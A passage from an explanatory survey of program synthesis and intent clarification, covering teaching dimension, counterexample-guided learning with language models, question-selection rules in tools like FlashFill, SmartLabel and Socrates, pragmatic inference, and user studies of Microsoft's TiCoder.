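With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the first proposal needs 369 tests and the second needs 439, but the user's prize draw has only 200 tickets. Somebody also has to know the right answer for each test.

The guarantee also weights cases by how often they occur. If one ticket in 10,000 carries the exempt seller's code, a random sample of 369 tickets will include none of them about 96% of the time. The program could get every one of those tickets wrong and still meet the 1% target. Users are also least likely to have thought of rare cases, so random testing tends to miss the cases that a specification is most likely to omit.

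A helpful teacher can do better than random tests by choosing the examples. The teaching dimension measures how many examples such a teacher needs. For each candidate, take the smallest number of labelled examples that rules out all the others. The teaching dimension of the set is the largest of these numbers:

TD(*C*) = max<sub>*c* in *C*</sub> (size of the smallest set of examples that only *c* fits).

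The teaching dimension is 2 for the ticket thresholds. To teach a threshold of 8, the teacher shows that someone with 8 tickets qualifies and someone with 7 does not. For the seller codes it is 1, because a single ticket with the exempt code is enough. If it is also possible that no code is exempt, there are 17 candidates. To show that no code is exempt, the teacher has to present a ticket for every code, since any code left out might be the exempt one. This raises the teaching dimension to 16, the highest possible value for 17 candidates, because one example is always enough to rule out each wrong candidate.

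Jha and Seshia give the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of examples that a synthesis loop needs. The bound holds if the examples alone must rule out every other candidate, but a learner that can ask an equivalence question may need fewer. With the same 17 candidates, the learner proposes that no code is exempt, and the teacher either answers "yes" or points to a ticket with the exempt code. The learner then needs at most one counterexample, because a "yes" rules out the other 16 candidates at once. A user who cannot give that "yes" has to check all 16 codes to be certain that none is exempt.

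Finding the smallest set of examples that identifies the right program can be hard even when that program is already known. Each example rules out some of the wrong candidates, and the task is to choose the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. This is the set cover problem, a standard hard problem that Jha and Seshia use to prove that synthesis with the minimum number of questions is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

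### Which counterexample should the teacher return?

People who debug software like small counterexamples because they are easier to understand. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, ask whether small counterexamples also let a synthesizer learn programs that it otherwise could not. In one example, a program should accept only the grid points in the rectangle from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The learner starts by accepting every point. A teacher that always returns the wrongly accepted point closest to the centre might give (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which together determine all four sides. If the teacher returns arbitrary wrongly accepted points instead, it is less obvious that the learner will ever finish, but Jha and Seshia prove that it can.

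Their general results, which they extend in the later paper, concern infinite sets of candidates. The learner receives a stream of correct behaviours as well as counterexamples, each of which is a behaviour that the proposal wrongly allows. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right program, even if it never knows that it has. Behaviours have an order, such as length, so that one can be smaller than another. A learner with bounded memory keeps its current proposal and a fixed amount of other information, while one with unbounded memory can store every example. The table compares what each can learn with what it could learn from arbitrary counterexamples:

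| Counterexamples the teacher returns | Bounded memory | Unbounded memory |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest one | the same | the same |
| Only those below a fixed size | less | less |
| Only those smaller than some correct behaviour already seen ("history-bounded") | some things more, some less | less |

Receiving the smallest counterexample instead of an arbitrary one doesn't increase what a learner can eventually learn, because the learner can find the smallest one itself. Suppose behaviours are numbers and the teacher returns 40. The learner goes through the smaller numbers that its proposal allows, in increasing order, and for each one it proposes a program that allows only that number. The first one that the teacher rejects is the smallest counterexample. This search might take 40 extra questions, and the choice of counterexample can greatly affect how quickly the learner succeeds. The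 learner that always proposes the lowest ticket threshold fails all 15 times if the teacher returns the smallest counterexample, but only once if the teacher returns the largest.

A limit on the size of counterexamples can hide the only useful one. Suppose the right program allows either every number or every number except one. Examples of correct behaviour can never show which, because a number missing from them may be allowed but not have come up yet. If the learner proposes to allow everything, an unrestricted teacher has to return the forbidden number if there is one, but a teacher that only returns numbers below 1,000 will never reveal that 5,000 is forbidden. Many verifiers have such a limit because they check only runs up to a certain length.

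A history-bounded teacher misses a different kind of counterexample. Suppose the program should allow either every number or every number up to some maximum. If there is a maximum, every counterexample is above it and every correct behaviour is at or below it, so this teacher can never return a counterexample. Testers who start from a correct run and make small changes to it may miss failures for the same reason.

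Surprisingly, this restriction can also help a learner with bounded memory, as the table shows. The teacher may return a number only if a larger correct one has already appeared, so its answers show how far the stream of correct behaviours has reached. In Jha and Seshia's proof, the learner uses this information to recover examples it has forgotten. A learner with unbounded memory forgets nothing, so the restriction only takes information away from it. The theory doesn't account for speed or how easy an example is to understand, so a tool designer can't use it to decide which counterexample to show a person.

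### Language models as learners

A solver that acts as the learner never repeats a proposal that a counterexample has already refuted. A language model might, so researchers have to test whether counterexamples help it.

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, had models infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, `a*b` matches any number of a's followed by a b. The star means "repeat any number of times", and expressions get harder when stars appear inside other stars. The model proposed an expression, and the teacher compared it with a hidden target and returned strings on which the two disagreed. In the baseline, the model received randomly chosen strings with correct labels instead. These are the success rates for the hardest expressions of two types:

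| Expressions | Random labelled strings | Counterexamples | Counterexamples with reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, stars nested four deep | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, stars nested two deep | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

For the simple expressions, the rise from 3.2% to 38.1% means 24 successes in 63 runs instead of 2. Most of the improvement in both rows came from the counterexamples themselves. "Reflection" gives the model its earlier reasoning along with the new counterexamples and asks it to explain what went wrong. "Repair" checks whether a proposal is a valid expression that fits all the counterexamples so far, and sends it back if not. Repair was useful because the models sometimes proposed expressions that contradicted examples they had already been given. These extra steps used more tokens, but without them, counterexamples used fewer tokens than random strings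 for most of the harder groups.

The form of the counterexamples also affected the success rate. Liu and colleagues grouped similar strings into patterns, so that `S[0-9]#run` stands for ten strings. On simple expressions with stars nested two deep, the full method succeeded in 85.7% of runs with grouped counterexamples and 47.6% with individual strings. A grouped counterexample contains more information than a single string, so the result does not show how well a model would do with the single failures that users typically report.

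These figures come from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting, gained less. With stars nested three deep, it went from 75.0% to 85.7%, while gpt-oss-120b went from 19.0% to 76.2%. This comparison used only one run per expression, but it suggests that a strong model can work out much of the pattern from random examples. Stronger models may still benefit on harder problems. With stars nested four deep, GPT-5.4 reached 85.7% with the full method, compared with 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b.

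*Counterexample Guided Learning* varies the examples that a model sees, while Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, vary how much it learns about each mistake. They started from 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, and had a language model translate them into logical formulas that a solver can check. They then asked the model 65 questions, each of which described a state of the machine and asked what it must do next. The solver rejected an answer if it could find a state of the machine that met all the requirements and matched the question but contradicted the answer. After a rejection the model could try again, up to five times. The conditions differed only in the feedback that came with a rejection:

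| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The requirements that the answer violated | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

The model got about half of the questions right on the first attempt in every condition, so the large differences come from later attempts. A bare rejection did not help. The model corrected 10.0% of its initially wrong answers after a bare rejection, compared with 12.1% after no feedback. Final accuracy was slightly higher with the bare rejection only because the model happened to do better on the first attempt. A system that collects only a thumbs-down from its users may therefore get no benefit from that feedback.

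The last step, from 80.0% to 98.5%, may look more impressive than it is, because the solver's counterexample can show the model the right answer. Suppose the requirements say that an alarm must sound once more than 400 mL has been infused, and the model's answer leaves the alarm off at 450 mL. The counterexample is a state that meets the requirements, so the alarm is on in that state. The halving bound for programs with many possible outputs similarly relied on the user supplying the correct output as well as objecting to the wrong one. This feedback is useful, but a user who notices only that something is wrong may be unable to give it.

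Both experiments also relied on a teacher with a formal target. Liu and colleagues' teacher had the hidden expression, and software can always determine whether two regular expressions match the same strings. They note that a teacher could instead work from tests or other known properties, but it would then miss any failure those didn't cover. The user of the prize draw has no formal target to give a teacher, and if they had one, they would not be looking for a program.

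Hall and Eiers' solver also worked from a substitute for the device makers' intentions, a language model's translation of their written requirements. Hall and Eiers used the same translation to generate the feedback and to score the answers, so an accuracy of 98.5% measures agreement with that translation. They acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the translation captures the original intent. When they had the model translate each requirement five times, 12 of the 64 received translations that differed in meaning. Two of the requirements set air-detection limits for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed about which limit applies at exactly 200. If a solver uses the reading the makers did not intend, its counterexamples will teach the model the wrong limit for that rate and raise its accuracy score.

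## Which questions should a system ask to find out which program the user wants?

A person with no formal specification can usually say what the right output is for a particular input, and a system can choose which input to ask about. Researchers have studied this choice mostly in programming by example, where the user gives a few inputs with the outputs they want and the system looks for a program that fits these examples.

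### Many programs fit a few examples

Suppose a spreadsheet contains the phone number 323-708-7700, and the user types (323) 708-7700 next to it. FlashFill has to find a program that turns the first into the second and apply it to the other rows. The "323" could be the first three characters of the input, everything before the first hyphen, or fixed text that belongs in every row. The rest of the number leaves similar choices. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that up to 10<sup>20</sup> programs in a typical language for such tasks can fit a single example.

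FlashFill stores them in a version space algebra, which keeps the parts of the programs separately. If there are four ways to produce the text in brackets and three ways to produce the rest, the system stores seven entries and records that any of the four can go with any of the three, which represents 12 programs. With 20 parts and ten ways to produce each, 200 entries represent 10<sup>20</sup> programs. When the user adds an example, the system can search the stored set instead of starting again. Le and colleagues found that this made synthesis 1.42 times as fast on average over 108 FlashFill tasks, which helps because users get frustrated if they wait more than a second or two.

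FlashFill can fill the column in only one way, so it scores the candidate programs with a ranking function and runs the highest-scoring one. Developers build such rankings with machine learning and a lot of manual adjustment. The ranking is often right, but someone has to notice when it is wrong.

Mistakes in a program's output can be hard to notice. In another task from Le and colleagues, the user wants 555 0122 to become (033) 555-0122, and 033 555 6694 to become (033) 555-6694. For the second number, the program might copy "033" from the input or write "033" whatever the input is. If it always writes "033", a later entry of 044 555 6694 also becomes (033) 555-6694. That looks like a valid phone number, so the user will find the mistake only by comparing it with the original, which few people will do for 20,000 rows.

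Reading the program is not much better. Le and colleagues quote a software expert on a program that FlashExtract, a related tool, produced: "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." They also found that users who can program were unsure what they wanted in unusual cases that the data might contain.

The system can find the doubtful rows more easily than the user can, because it can search for inputs on which the candidate programs disagree and ask the user about one of them. Le and colleagues report that a 2015 user study compared this approach with two others, in which users either supplied more examples themselves or chose from programs paraphrased in English. Users reached the right program much faster, and were more confident in it, when the system asked about a row on which the two top-ranked programs disagreed.

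### Three rules for choosing a question

These five programs all turn 323-708-7700 into (323) 708-7700. The weights are invented and represent the system's estimate of how likely each program is to be the one the user wants.

| Program | What it writes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | the first group of digits in brackets, then the rest unchanged | 40% |
| B | the first group in brackets, then the other two groups joined by a hyphen | 30% |
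| C | always "(323)", then the other two groups joined by a hyphen | 10% |
| D | always "(323)", then the last seven digits with a hyphen after the third | 10% |
| E | "(323) 708-7700" in every row | 10% |

C and D differ only when something follows the number, such as an extension. Suppose the system can ask about one of three other rows. Each of the rules below picks a different one:

| Row | Possible outputs | Candidates removed in the worst case | Entropy of the answer | Ranking-based score |
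|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555-988-0139 | (555) 988-0139 from A and B; (323) 988-0139 from C and D; (323) 708-7700 from E | **3 of 5** | 1.16 bits | 10% |
| 323.988.0139 | (323) 988.0139 from A; (323) 988-0139 from B, C and D; (323) 708-7700 from E | 2 of 5 | **1.36 bits** | 10% |
| 323.708.7700 | (323) 708.7700 from A; (323) 708-7700 from B, C, D and E | 1 of 5 | 0.97 bits | **30%** |

Worst-case elimination ignores the weights. For each row, it finds the largest number of programs that any answer could leave, and it picks the row where that number is smallest. For 555-988-0139, no answer leaves more than two programs.

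The second rule picks the row whose answer is hardest to predict. Tiwari and colleagues measure this by entropy, which is −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* over the possible answers, where *p* is the probability of each. For 323.988.0139, the answers have probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, which gives 1.36 bits. Once we know the program, we know its output, so the average uncertainty about the program after the answer is

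H(program given answer) = H(program) − H(answer).

Here it falls from 2.05 bits to 0.69. The system therefore learns most, on average, from the question whose answer it knows least about.

Le and colleagues' ranking-based disambiguation score is less obvious. For each possible answer, it takes the best-ranked program that would survive, and the score of the question is the lowest of these values:

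score(*q*) = min over answers *r* of (max ranking of any program that fits *r*).

We can use the weights as rankings. For 323.708.7700, one answer leaves A as the best program, at 40%, and the other leaves B, at 30%, so the score is 30%. The rule favours questions on which another highly ranked program gives a different output from the top program. If even the best question scores below a threshold, the system stops asking and accepts its top program as correct.

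An additional unlikely answer lowers a question's score, even though it does the user no harm. Suppose the sheet also contained 555.988.0139. A, B and E would each give a different output for it, and C and D would share a fourth. The answer would have an entropy of 1.85 bits, making this row the most informative of the four. But one possible answer would leave only E, so the row would score just 10%, and the ranking-based rule would still choose 323.708.7700. Le and colleagues present the score as one general-purpose option, and found that different functions worked well for different languages.

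Finding the shortest sequence of questions is NP-hard, so all three rules are greedy and choose only the best next question. This is often good enough. For the 16 ticket thresholds in the last section, the first two rules finish in four questions if all thresholds are equally likely. But they can't help if every available question is uninformative, as with the 16 seller codes, where asking about one code gives only 0.34 bits of information.

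The entropy rule also needs a correction if users make mistakes. An answer can be hard to predict because the candidates disagree or because the user is guessing, and the system learns nothing from a guess. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) asks people to choose between the outputs of database queries. To account for mistakes, its calculation of expected information gain includes a model of how the person responds. It also looks for simple databases, since an informative question doesn't help if the person can't work out the answer.

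### Do these questions save the user any work?

Le and colleagues tested their score on 457 text transformation tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly. In the baseline, the user read down the column to the first wrong row and supplied the right output for it. In the other condition, the system chose the rows and kept asking until the score fell below the threshold.

The system stopped with a wrong program in only two of the 457 tasks. In 342 tasks it asked no unnecessary questions, and in the others it usually asked one or two after it already had the right program. It reduced the number of rows the user had to check only slightly, from an average of 1.45 to 1.32. The user checked fewer rows in 113 tasks, more in 71, and the same number in 273.

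These averages probably understate the benefit. In 308 of the tasks, the baseline user checked only one row, but that count leaves out the reading needed to confirm that all the other rows are right. The simulated user stops when the program is correct, while a real user isn't told when that happens. On the other hand, the researchers set the threshold to the mean score over the same 457 tasks, so the system might do worse on new ones.

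They also tried different kinds of question on 77 tasks that involved splitting log file lines into fields. With randomly chosen examples, the user had to provide 8.81 inputs on average. This fell only to 8.54 when the system asked, after the first example, whether one particular position was a split. It fell to 6.98 when the system alternated the user's examples with questions about whether a whole set of positions was right. Each of those questions covers many positions, so the user doesn't have to mark them one by one.

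The rules differ more on harder tasks. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SmartLabel, a tool for synthesizing programs that rely partly on neural networks, such as one that crops everyone holding a baseball bat out of a photo collection. If the network misses a bat, the right program gives the wrong output on that photo, and an ordinary synthesizer will discard that program. SmartLabel has the network return a set of labels that contains the true one with high probability, and it keeps a program if at least one combination of those labels makes it fit the user's examples.

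This leaves more candidates, so the choice of question matters more. In one example, the user has a list of four handwritten digits and says that the program should return 2. The network reads them as 3, 0 or 8, 6 or 9, and 7. Four programs are still possible:

- count the digits above 5
- count the digits between 6 and 9, excluding both
- count the digits below 4
- count the digits between 2 and 8, excluding both

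SmartLabel can ask the user to read a digit. If the second digit is 0, the second program can no longer return 2. If it is 8, the first and third programs can no longer return 2. Any answer about the second digit removes at least one of the four programs, so that question has a "pruning power" of 25%. Asking about the third digit has a pruning power of 0, because all four programs remain if the answer is 9.

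Barnaby, Chen and colleagues compared this worst-case rule with two others on 112 tasks, again with simulated answers. One alternative maximised the expected share of programs removed, using the network's own confidence to estimate how likely each answer was. The other picked questions at random. The table gives the average number of questions before the remaining programs all behaved alike:

| Tasks | Worst case | Expected | Random |
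|---|---|---|---|
| Image editing | 5.0 | 6.3 | 113.4 |
| Image search | 6.4 | 6.5 | 145.8 |
| Arithmetic on images of digits | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| All | 4.9 | 7.9 | 93.9 |

The sets initially contained about 1,500 programs on average. Singling out one of them could take 11 yes-or-no questions. SmartLabel can need fewer questions because each has about ten possible answers and because it can stop while several equivalent programs remain.

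Random questions are clearly a bad idea. The other two rules differ mostly on the arithmetic tasks and hardly at all on image search. Barnaby, Chen and colleagues explain that networks sometimes assign high probabilities to wrong answers, so the expected rule selects misleading questions. This is a problem with the probabilities and doesn't show that averaging is worse in general. A spreadsheet tool that ranks its programs well might well do better with the entropy rule. The worst-case rule is safer when nobody knows how good the probabilities are.

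### Asking about behaviour instead of outputs

All these systems ask questions about concrete inputs, and these can be tedious to answer. For example, the most informative photo in an album may be a crowd scene in which the user has to mark thirty faces. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that instead asks multiple-choice questions about what the program should do.

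In one example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She supplies one edited photo, and at least four programs fit it. One leaves Alice unblurred, another everyone who is smiling, another everyone who is blonde, and another whoever is furthest to the left. Socrates then asks who should stay unblurred in an imaginary photo. In it, Alice is blonde and smiling but not furthest left, person X is smiling and furthest left but not blonde, and person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor furthest left.

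- only Alice
- Alice and X
- Alice and Y
- none of the above

Formally, a question consists of a precondition φ and competing postconditions ψ<sub>1</sub>, …, ψ<sub>*k*</sub>. Every candidate must satisfy exactly one of the postconditions whenever φ holds. The question's disambiguation power is the share of candidates that any answer is sure to remove:

DP = 1 − (size of the largest group of candidates that share an answer) / (number of candidates).

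If Alice's four programs were the only candidates, each answer would rule out three of them, so the disambiguation power would be 75%. This measure is worst-case elimination again, applied to descriptions of behaviour instead of individual rows. Socrates also subtracts a penalty for complexity, because a question that separates all the candidates may be too complicated to follow.

To build a question, it first works out conditions under which the outputs of each pair of candidates must differ. It combines some of these into a precondition that separates as many pairs as possible without becoming too long. Then it groups the candidates by what they do under that precondition, merges the groups into at most four of similar size, and finds a short condition that distinguishes each group from the rest. Finally, a language model translates the result into English. Nothing checks the translation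 formally, but Barnaby, Ding and colleagues consider the risk negligible because the logical conditions are simple.

The choice of precondition affects how much the user has to do. Making Socrates use the first condition that separated any two programs shortened the preconditions by a third but doubled the number of questions.

In tests on 157 tasks involving tables, JSON (a text format for nested data), image editing and image search, Socrates found the right program every time when its questions were answered correctly. Earlier methods reportedly failed on up to 36% of benchmarks, though their overall failure rates were lower, at about 23% and 24% for two methods on tables and JSON, and about 15% for SmartLabel on images.

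SmartLabel had solved 98% of its tasks in 2025, when a program counted as right if it behaved correctly on every image in a fixed collection. In 2026, a program had to behave correctly on all possible inputs. The earlier methods often fail this stricter test because they stop when the remaining candidates agree on a fixed set of inputs, and then pick one at random. The looser standard may be enough if Alice only wants to edit the photos she already has, but not if she plans to use the program on next year's photos. The results for tables and JSON also depend on the sets of inputs that the researchers generated for the earlier methods, which they kept small enough for each question to take no more than ten seconds to compute.

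To find out whether people can answer these questions, the researchers recruited 18 computer science students. Each student worked in three of the four domains. In each domain, they did one task with Socrates and another with an older tool that asked for the output on a particular input. The students read a short description of what the program should do, looked at an example, and then answered all the tool's questions.

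| Domain | Correct answers, multiple choice | Correct answers, labelled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The rise from 64.1% to 88.5% is 24 percentage points, which Barnaby, Ding and colleagues report as a relative gain of 38%. The average time per question was about the same, except that typing out a whole table took longer. Some of the gain comes from the format itself, because people who guess are right a quarter of the time when they choose among four options and almost never when they have to write a whole table. This hardly matters if the aim is to get right answers.

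The students had been told what the program should do, which matters more. The study measures whether people can use a requirement they already know to answer questions. It doesn't cover users who haven't decided what they want, and the options they are shown might influence what they decide.

Socrates asks about four questions per task, and a single wrong answer is enough to remove the program the user wanted. At 88.5% accuracy per question, a user will get all four right about 61% of the time if mistakes are independent, compared with 17% for labelled inputs. A later section covers how a system might recover the program after a wrong answer.

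### What if the right program is not a candidate?

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues prove that Socrates always ends with a program equivalent to the intended one if the candidate set is finite and contains that program, and the user answers every question correctly. For programs with loops, their implementation guarantees equivalence only up to a fixed number of repetitions. *Synthesizing Queries via Interactive Sketching* (2019) describes a system that asks the user to approve one refinement of a partial program at a time. This system is guaranteed to find the right program in a reasonable number of steps if the user's initial sketch can be completed into that program and the user answers correctly.

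Barnaby, Ding and colleagues made sure the right program was always among the candidates in their experiments. The score of 100% therefore doesn't measure how often a real synthesizer would include the right program.

If the right program is missing, the user's answers may eventually contradict every candidate. This is the better outcome, because the system can at least report that it has failed. Le and colleagues' system asks about whole sets of split positions to detect this early. It asks when only one remaining program fits the user's examples, so a "no" means that no program in its language will do. Socrates offers no answer that means the right program is missing. In the question about Alice's photo, "none of the above" just selects the remaining candidates, such as the one that spares whoever is furthest left.

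A worse outcome is that the system never asks about the missing requirement. These methods look for inputs on which the candidates disagree. `keep_one` and `drop_repeated` both leave the 0 from a single unreadable ticket in the list, so the system has no reason to ask about it. It will ask about repeated numbers, get a correct answer and stop. Good questions can reveal which candidate the user prefers, but a requirement that all the candidates violate will come up only by luck, for example if a question happens to contain a 0.

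### Why did the user choose this example?

A system can sometimes learn more from an example without asking anything, by considering why the user chose it. If a friend explains a rule with an odd example, we assume they had a reason for choosing it. Linguists call the study of such inferences pragmatics. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to program synthesis. Its system checks whether a program fits the example and whether somebody who wanted that program would have chosen this example to explain it.

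Suppose a user gives the example that [1,2,2] should become [1,2], and that the system considers three programs and two possible inputs:

| Program | Output for [1,2,2] | Output for [2,1,2] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy of each number | [1,2] | [2,1] |
| Remove a repeat only if it directly follows the same number | [1,2] | [2,1,2] |
| Leave the list unchanged | [1,2,2] | [2,1,2] |

The first two programs fit. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (2022) describes the reasoning as a game between a speaker, who picks examples, and a listener, who infers the program. It has three steps:

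1. A literal listener gives equal probability to every program that fits. For the example [1,2,2] → [1,2], that is 1/2 for each of the first two programs.
2. A pragmatic speaker prefers examples that would lead the literal listener to the right program. Someone who wants to keep one copy of each number could show that [2,1,2] becomes [2,1], which only that program does. This example would succeed with probability 1, and the other with probability 1/2, so the speaker picks [1,2,2] only 1/3 of the time. Someone who wants to remove only adjacent repeats has no such advantage, because each of their two examples leaves two programs. They pick [1,2,2] half the time.
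3. A pragmatic listener compares those two figures, 1/3 and 1/2. The program that removes only adjacent repeats gets 60%, and the one that keeps a single copy gets 40%.

In other words, if the user had wanted to remove all repeats, they would probably have shown one where the repeated numbers were apart.

But people don't necessarily choose examples to be informative. Many people who wanted to keep one copy of each number would type [1,2,2] first. For them, the pragmatic system does worse than the literal one, which would have left the two programs tied. The method depends on an accurate model of how people choose examples.

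Pu and colleagues have some evidence that people choose informative examples. They built a synthesizer for patterns on a small grid and tested two versions in a user study. Participants communicated more effectively with the pragmatic version, which considered why a user would choose particular examples, than with one that only checked whether programs fit them. Their examples were therefore informative enough for the extra reasoning to help. This may not carry over to ordinary work. Someone trying to convey a pattern to a machine has a reason to pick informative examples, but someone filling in a column of phone numbers will probably start with the top row.

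The choice of row can still be informative, but the system needs a different model to interpret it. The simulated user in Le and colleagues' baseline always corrects the first wrong row. If that user corrects row 7, the system can conclude that rows 1 to 6 were already right, which gives it six more examples. If a real user corrected row 7 only because they noticed it first, the same conclusion could rule out the program they want.

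The calculation also takes a lot of computing time, because it compares each program with the others and each example with those the user could have given instead. This is easy for three programs and two lists, but impractical for 10<sup>20</sup> programs without approximations.

A system can use the 60% and 40% as weights when it decides whether another question is worth the user's time, instead of relying on the guess. Here one question is enough. The two programs give different outputs for [2,1,2], so asking the user for the right output shows which program they want, whatever their reason for choosing the first example.

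## How can users clarify what they want when a language model writes the code?

FlashFill can keep track of every program in its small language that fits the user's examples. A language model can turn an English sentence into almost any program, but no system can list all the programs the model might write. The system has to sample a limited number of programs from the model, such as 100, and use them as its candidate set.

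The programs a model generates may not include the one the user wants. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, drew 100 programs per problem from each of seven models. GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4, wrote at least one correct program for 87.4% of the problems in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, and for 89.0% of those in HumanEval. For the rest, about one problem in eight or nine, asking the user questions about the samples could not have led to a correct program.

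The samples may also share a misreading. If all 100 programs for "remove duplicates" work like `keep_one`, they agree on every list, which can make an ambiguous request look clear. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this problem in *LHAW*. They deleted details from tasks in a simulated software company and had agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, attempt each of 233 shortened versions several times. In 18 of these, every attempt ended in the same wrong result, because the shortened request was a complete task in its own right. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" might become "find all users", which gives no sign that an age range is missing. Pu and colleagues left these 18 out of their benchmark, which suited their purpose but removed the cases where agreement is most misleading.

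### Asking the user to approve tests

TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research, has the model write tests as well as programs, and asks the user about the tests. Lahiri illustrates it with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." The tool works like this:

1. The model writes a set of programs and a set of tests. Each test is an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every program on every test.
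3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the program need not handle this input.
5. TiCoder removes the programs that contradict the answer and goes back to step 3, until it reaches a limit or runs out of tests.
6. It ranks the surviving programs and returns them with the tests that the user approved.

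Fakhoury and colleagues think a solver can't feasibly find distinguishing inputs for programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, so TiCoder relies on the language model to generate them.

Suppose the model writes these four programs for Lahiri's request:

| Program returns | Lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | Lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
|---|---|---|
| A: every entry of the first list that also occurs in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] |
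| B: each shared number, as often as both lists contain it | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| C: each shared number once | [2,3] | [2] |
| D: numbers in the same position in both lists | [ ] | [2] |

The model also proposes two tests, that the first pair of lists should give [2,3] and that the second should give [2,2]. TiCoder scores a test by

score = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures).

The [2,3] test scores 1/3 because three programs pass and one fails. The [2,2] test scores 1 because two pass and two fail, so TiCoder shows it to the user first. (For yes-or-no questions, choosing the test with the highest score is the same as worst-case elimination.) The user rejects [2,2], which removes A and B, and then approves [2,3], which removes D and leaves C. In Lahiri's dialogue, the user gives the same two answers in the opposite order, which shows that the user wants a set, without repeats.

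If the model had written only A and B, both tests would have scored 0, and a "no" to [2,2] would have left TiCoder with no program.

When several programs remain, TiCoder ranks them by how many of the generated tests they pass. This is a weak guide, because the same model wrote both the programs and the tests. In one of Fakhoury and colleagues' examples, two of three generated tests were wrong. Before the user had answered anything, the ranking put a faulty program first and the only correct one last.

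Asking the user about a test can also fail to rule out any programs. One MBPP problem is to find the proportion of zeros in a list, and the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 distinct programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignores crashes when it scores tests, so this test got a high score of 8/11. But the reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the simulated user could only answer that the input did not matter, and TiCoder removed no programs.

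### How well does TiCoder work?

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the approach on 15 people, six from industry and nine from academia. Lahiri calls them professional developers, which does not fit the original list of participants. Each person did three short tasks. In each task, they saw up to five Python programs and had to find the correct one or report that none was correct. For one task, they had only the programs. For another, they first approved or rejected two generated tests. For the third, they saw the inputs of two tests and typed the outputs.

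| | Programs only | Approve or reject tests | Type the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. The differences in time were not significant either, so answering the questions did not noticeably slow people down.

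People did worse when they typed the outputs because they had to work out the answers themselves, whereas they only had to recognize an output the tool got right. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that output approved it. Half of those who had to supply the output typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it.

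The conditions also favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that each eliminated one or two of the five programs, so people who answered correctly had fewer programs to check. They also added the correct program from the benchmark to the list, so it could disappear only if someone answered a test wrongly. The study shows that tests help people recognize a correct program in a short list, but not how often a model's list would include one.

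A separate experiment on 591 benchmark problems used no people. A program answered each question by running the benchmark's reference solution, so the answers were always right. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by TiCoder's top-ranked program for two of the seven models:

| Model and problems | Random sample, no questions | One yes-or-no answer | Five yes-or-no answers | Five answers with corrected outputs | At least one of 100 samples correct |
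|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 85.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.7 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.5 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 | 91.5 |

GPT-4-32k got most of its benefit from the first answer. On MBPP, five corrected answers brought it within two points of the highest score its samples allowed, so better samples would help it more than further questions. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 45.97 percentage points after five answers, but the individual results for all the models average about 33.5.

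The other models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, text-davinci-003 and two small open models from Salesforce. All are now old, and the first TiCoder paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), used OpenAI's Codex. On HumanEval, code-davinci-002 gained 54 points from five corrected answers and GPT-4-32k gained 22, so current models would probably gain less on problems this short. Most later experiments use larger tasks and let the model write its questions in English.

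### Questions in plain English

A model could ask, "Should a number that appears twice in both lists appear twice in the result?" instead of proposing [2,2]. This question covers many inputs at once, as Socrates' questions do. A model can also ask about details that are hard to express as a test, such as which of three files contains the ticket numbers.

The disadvantage is that the model may not follow the answer when it is added to the prompt. TiCoder instead runs each program and discards any that contradicts the user's answer. For comparison, Fakhoury and colleagues put all the grading tests in GPT-4-32k's prompt, and its programs still failed about 19% of the time on MBPP and 30% on HumanEval. TiCoder did slightly better on MBPP and clearly better on HumanEval with a single yes-or-no answer.

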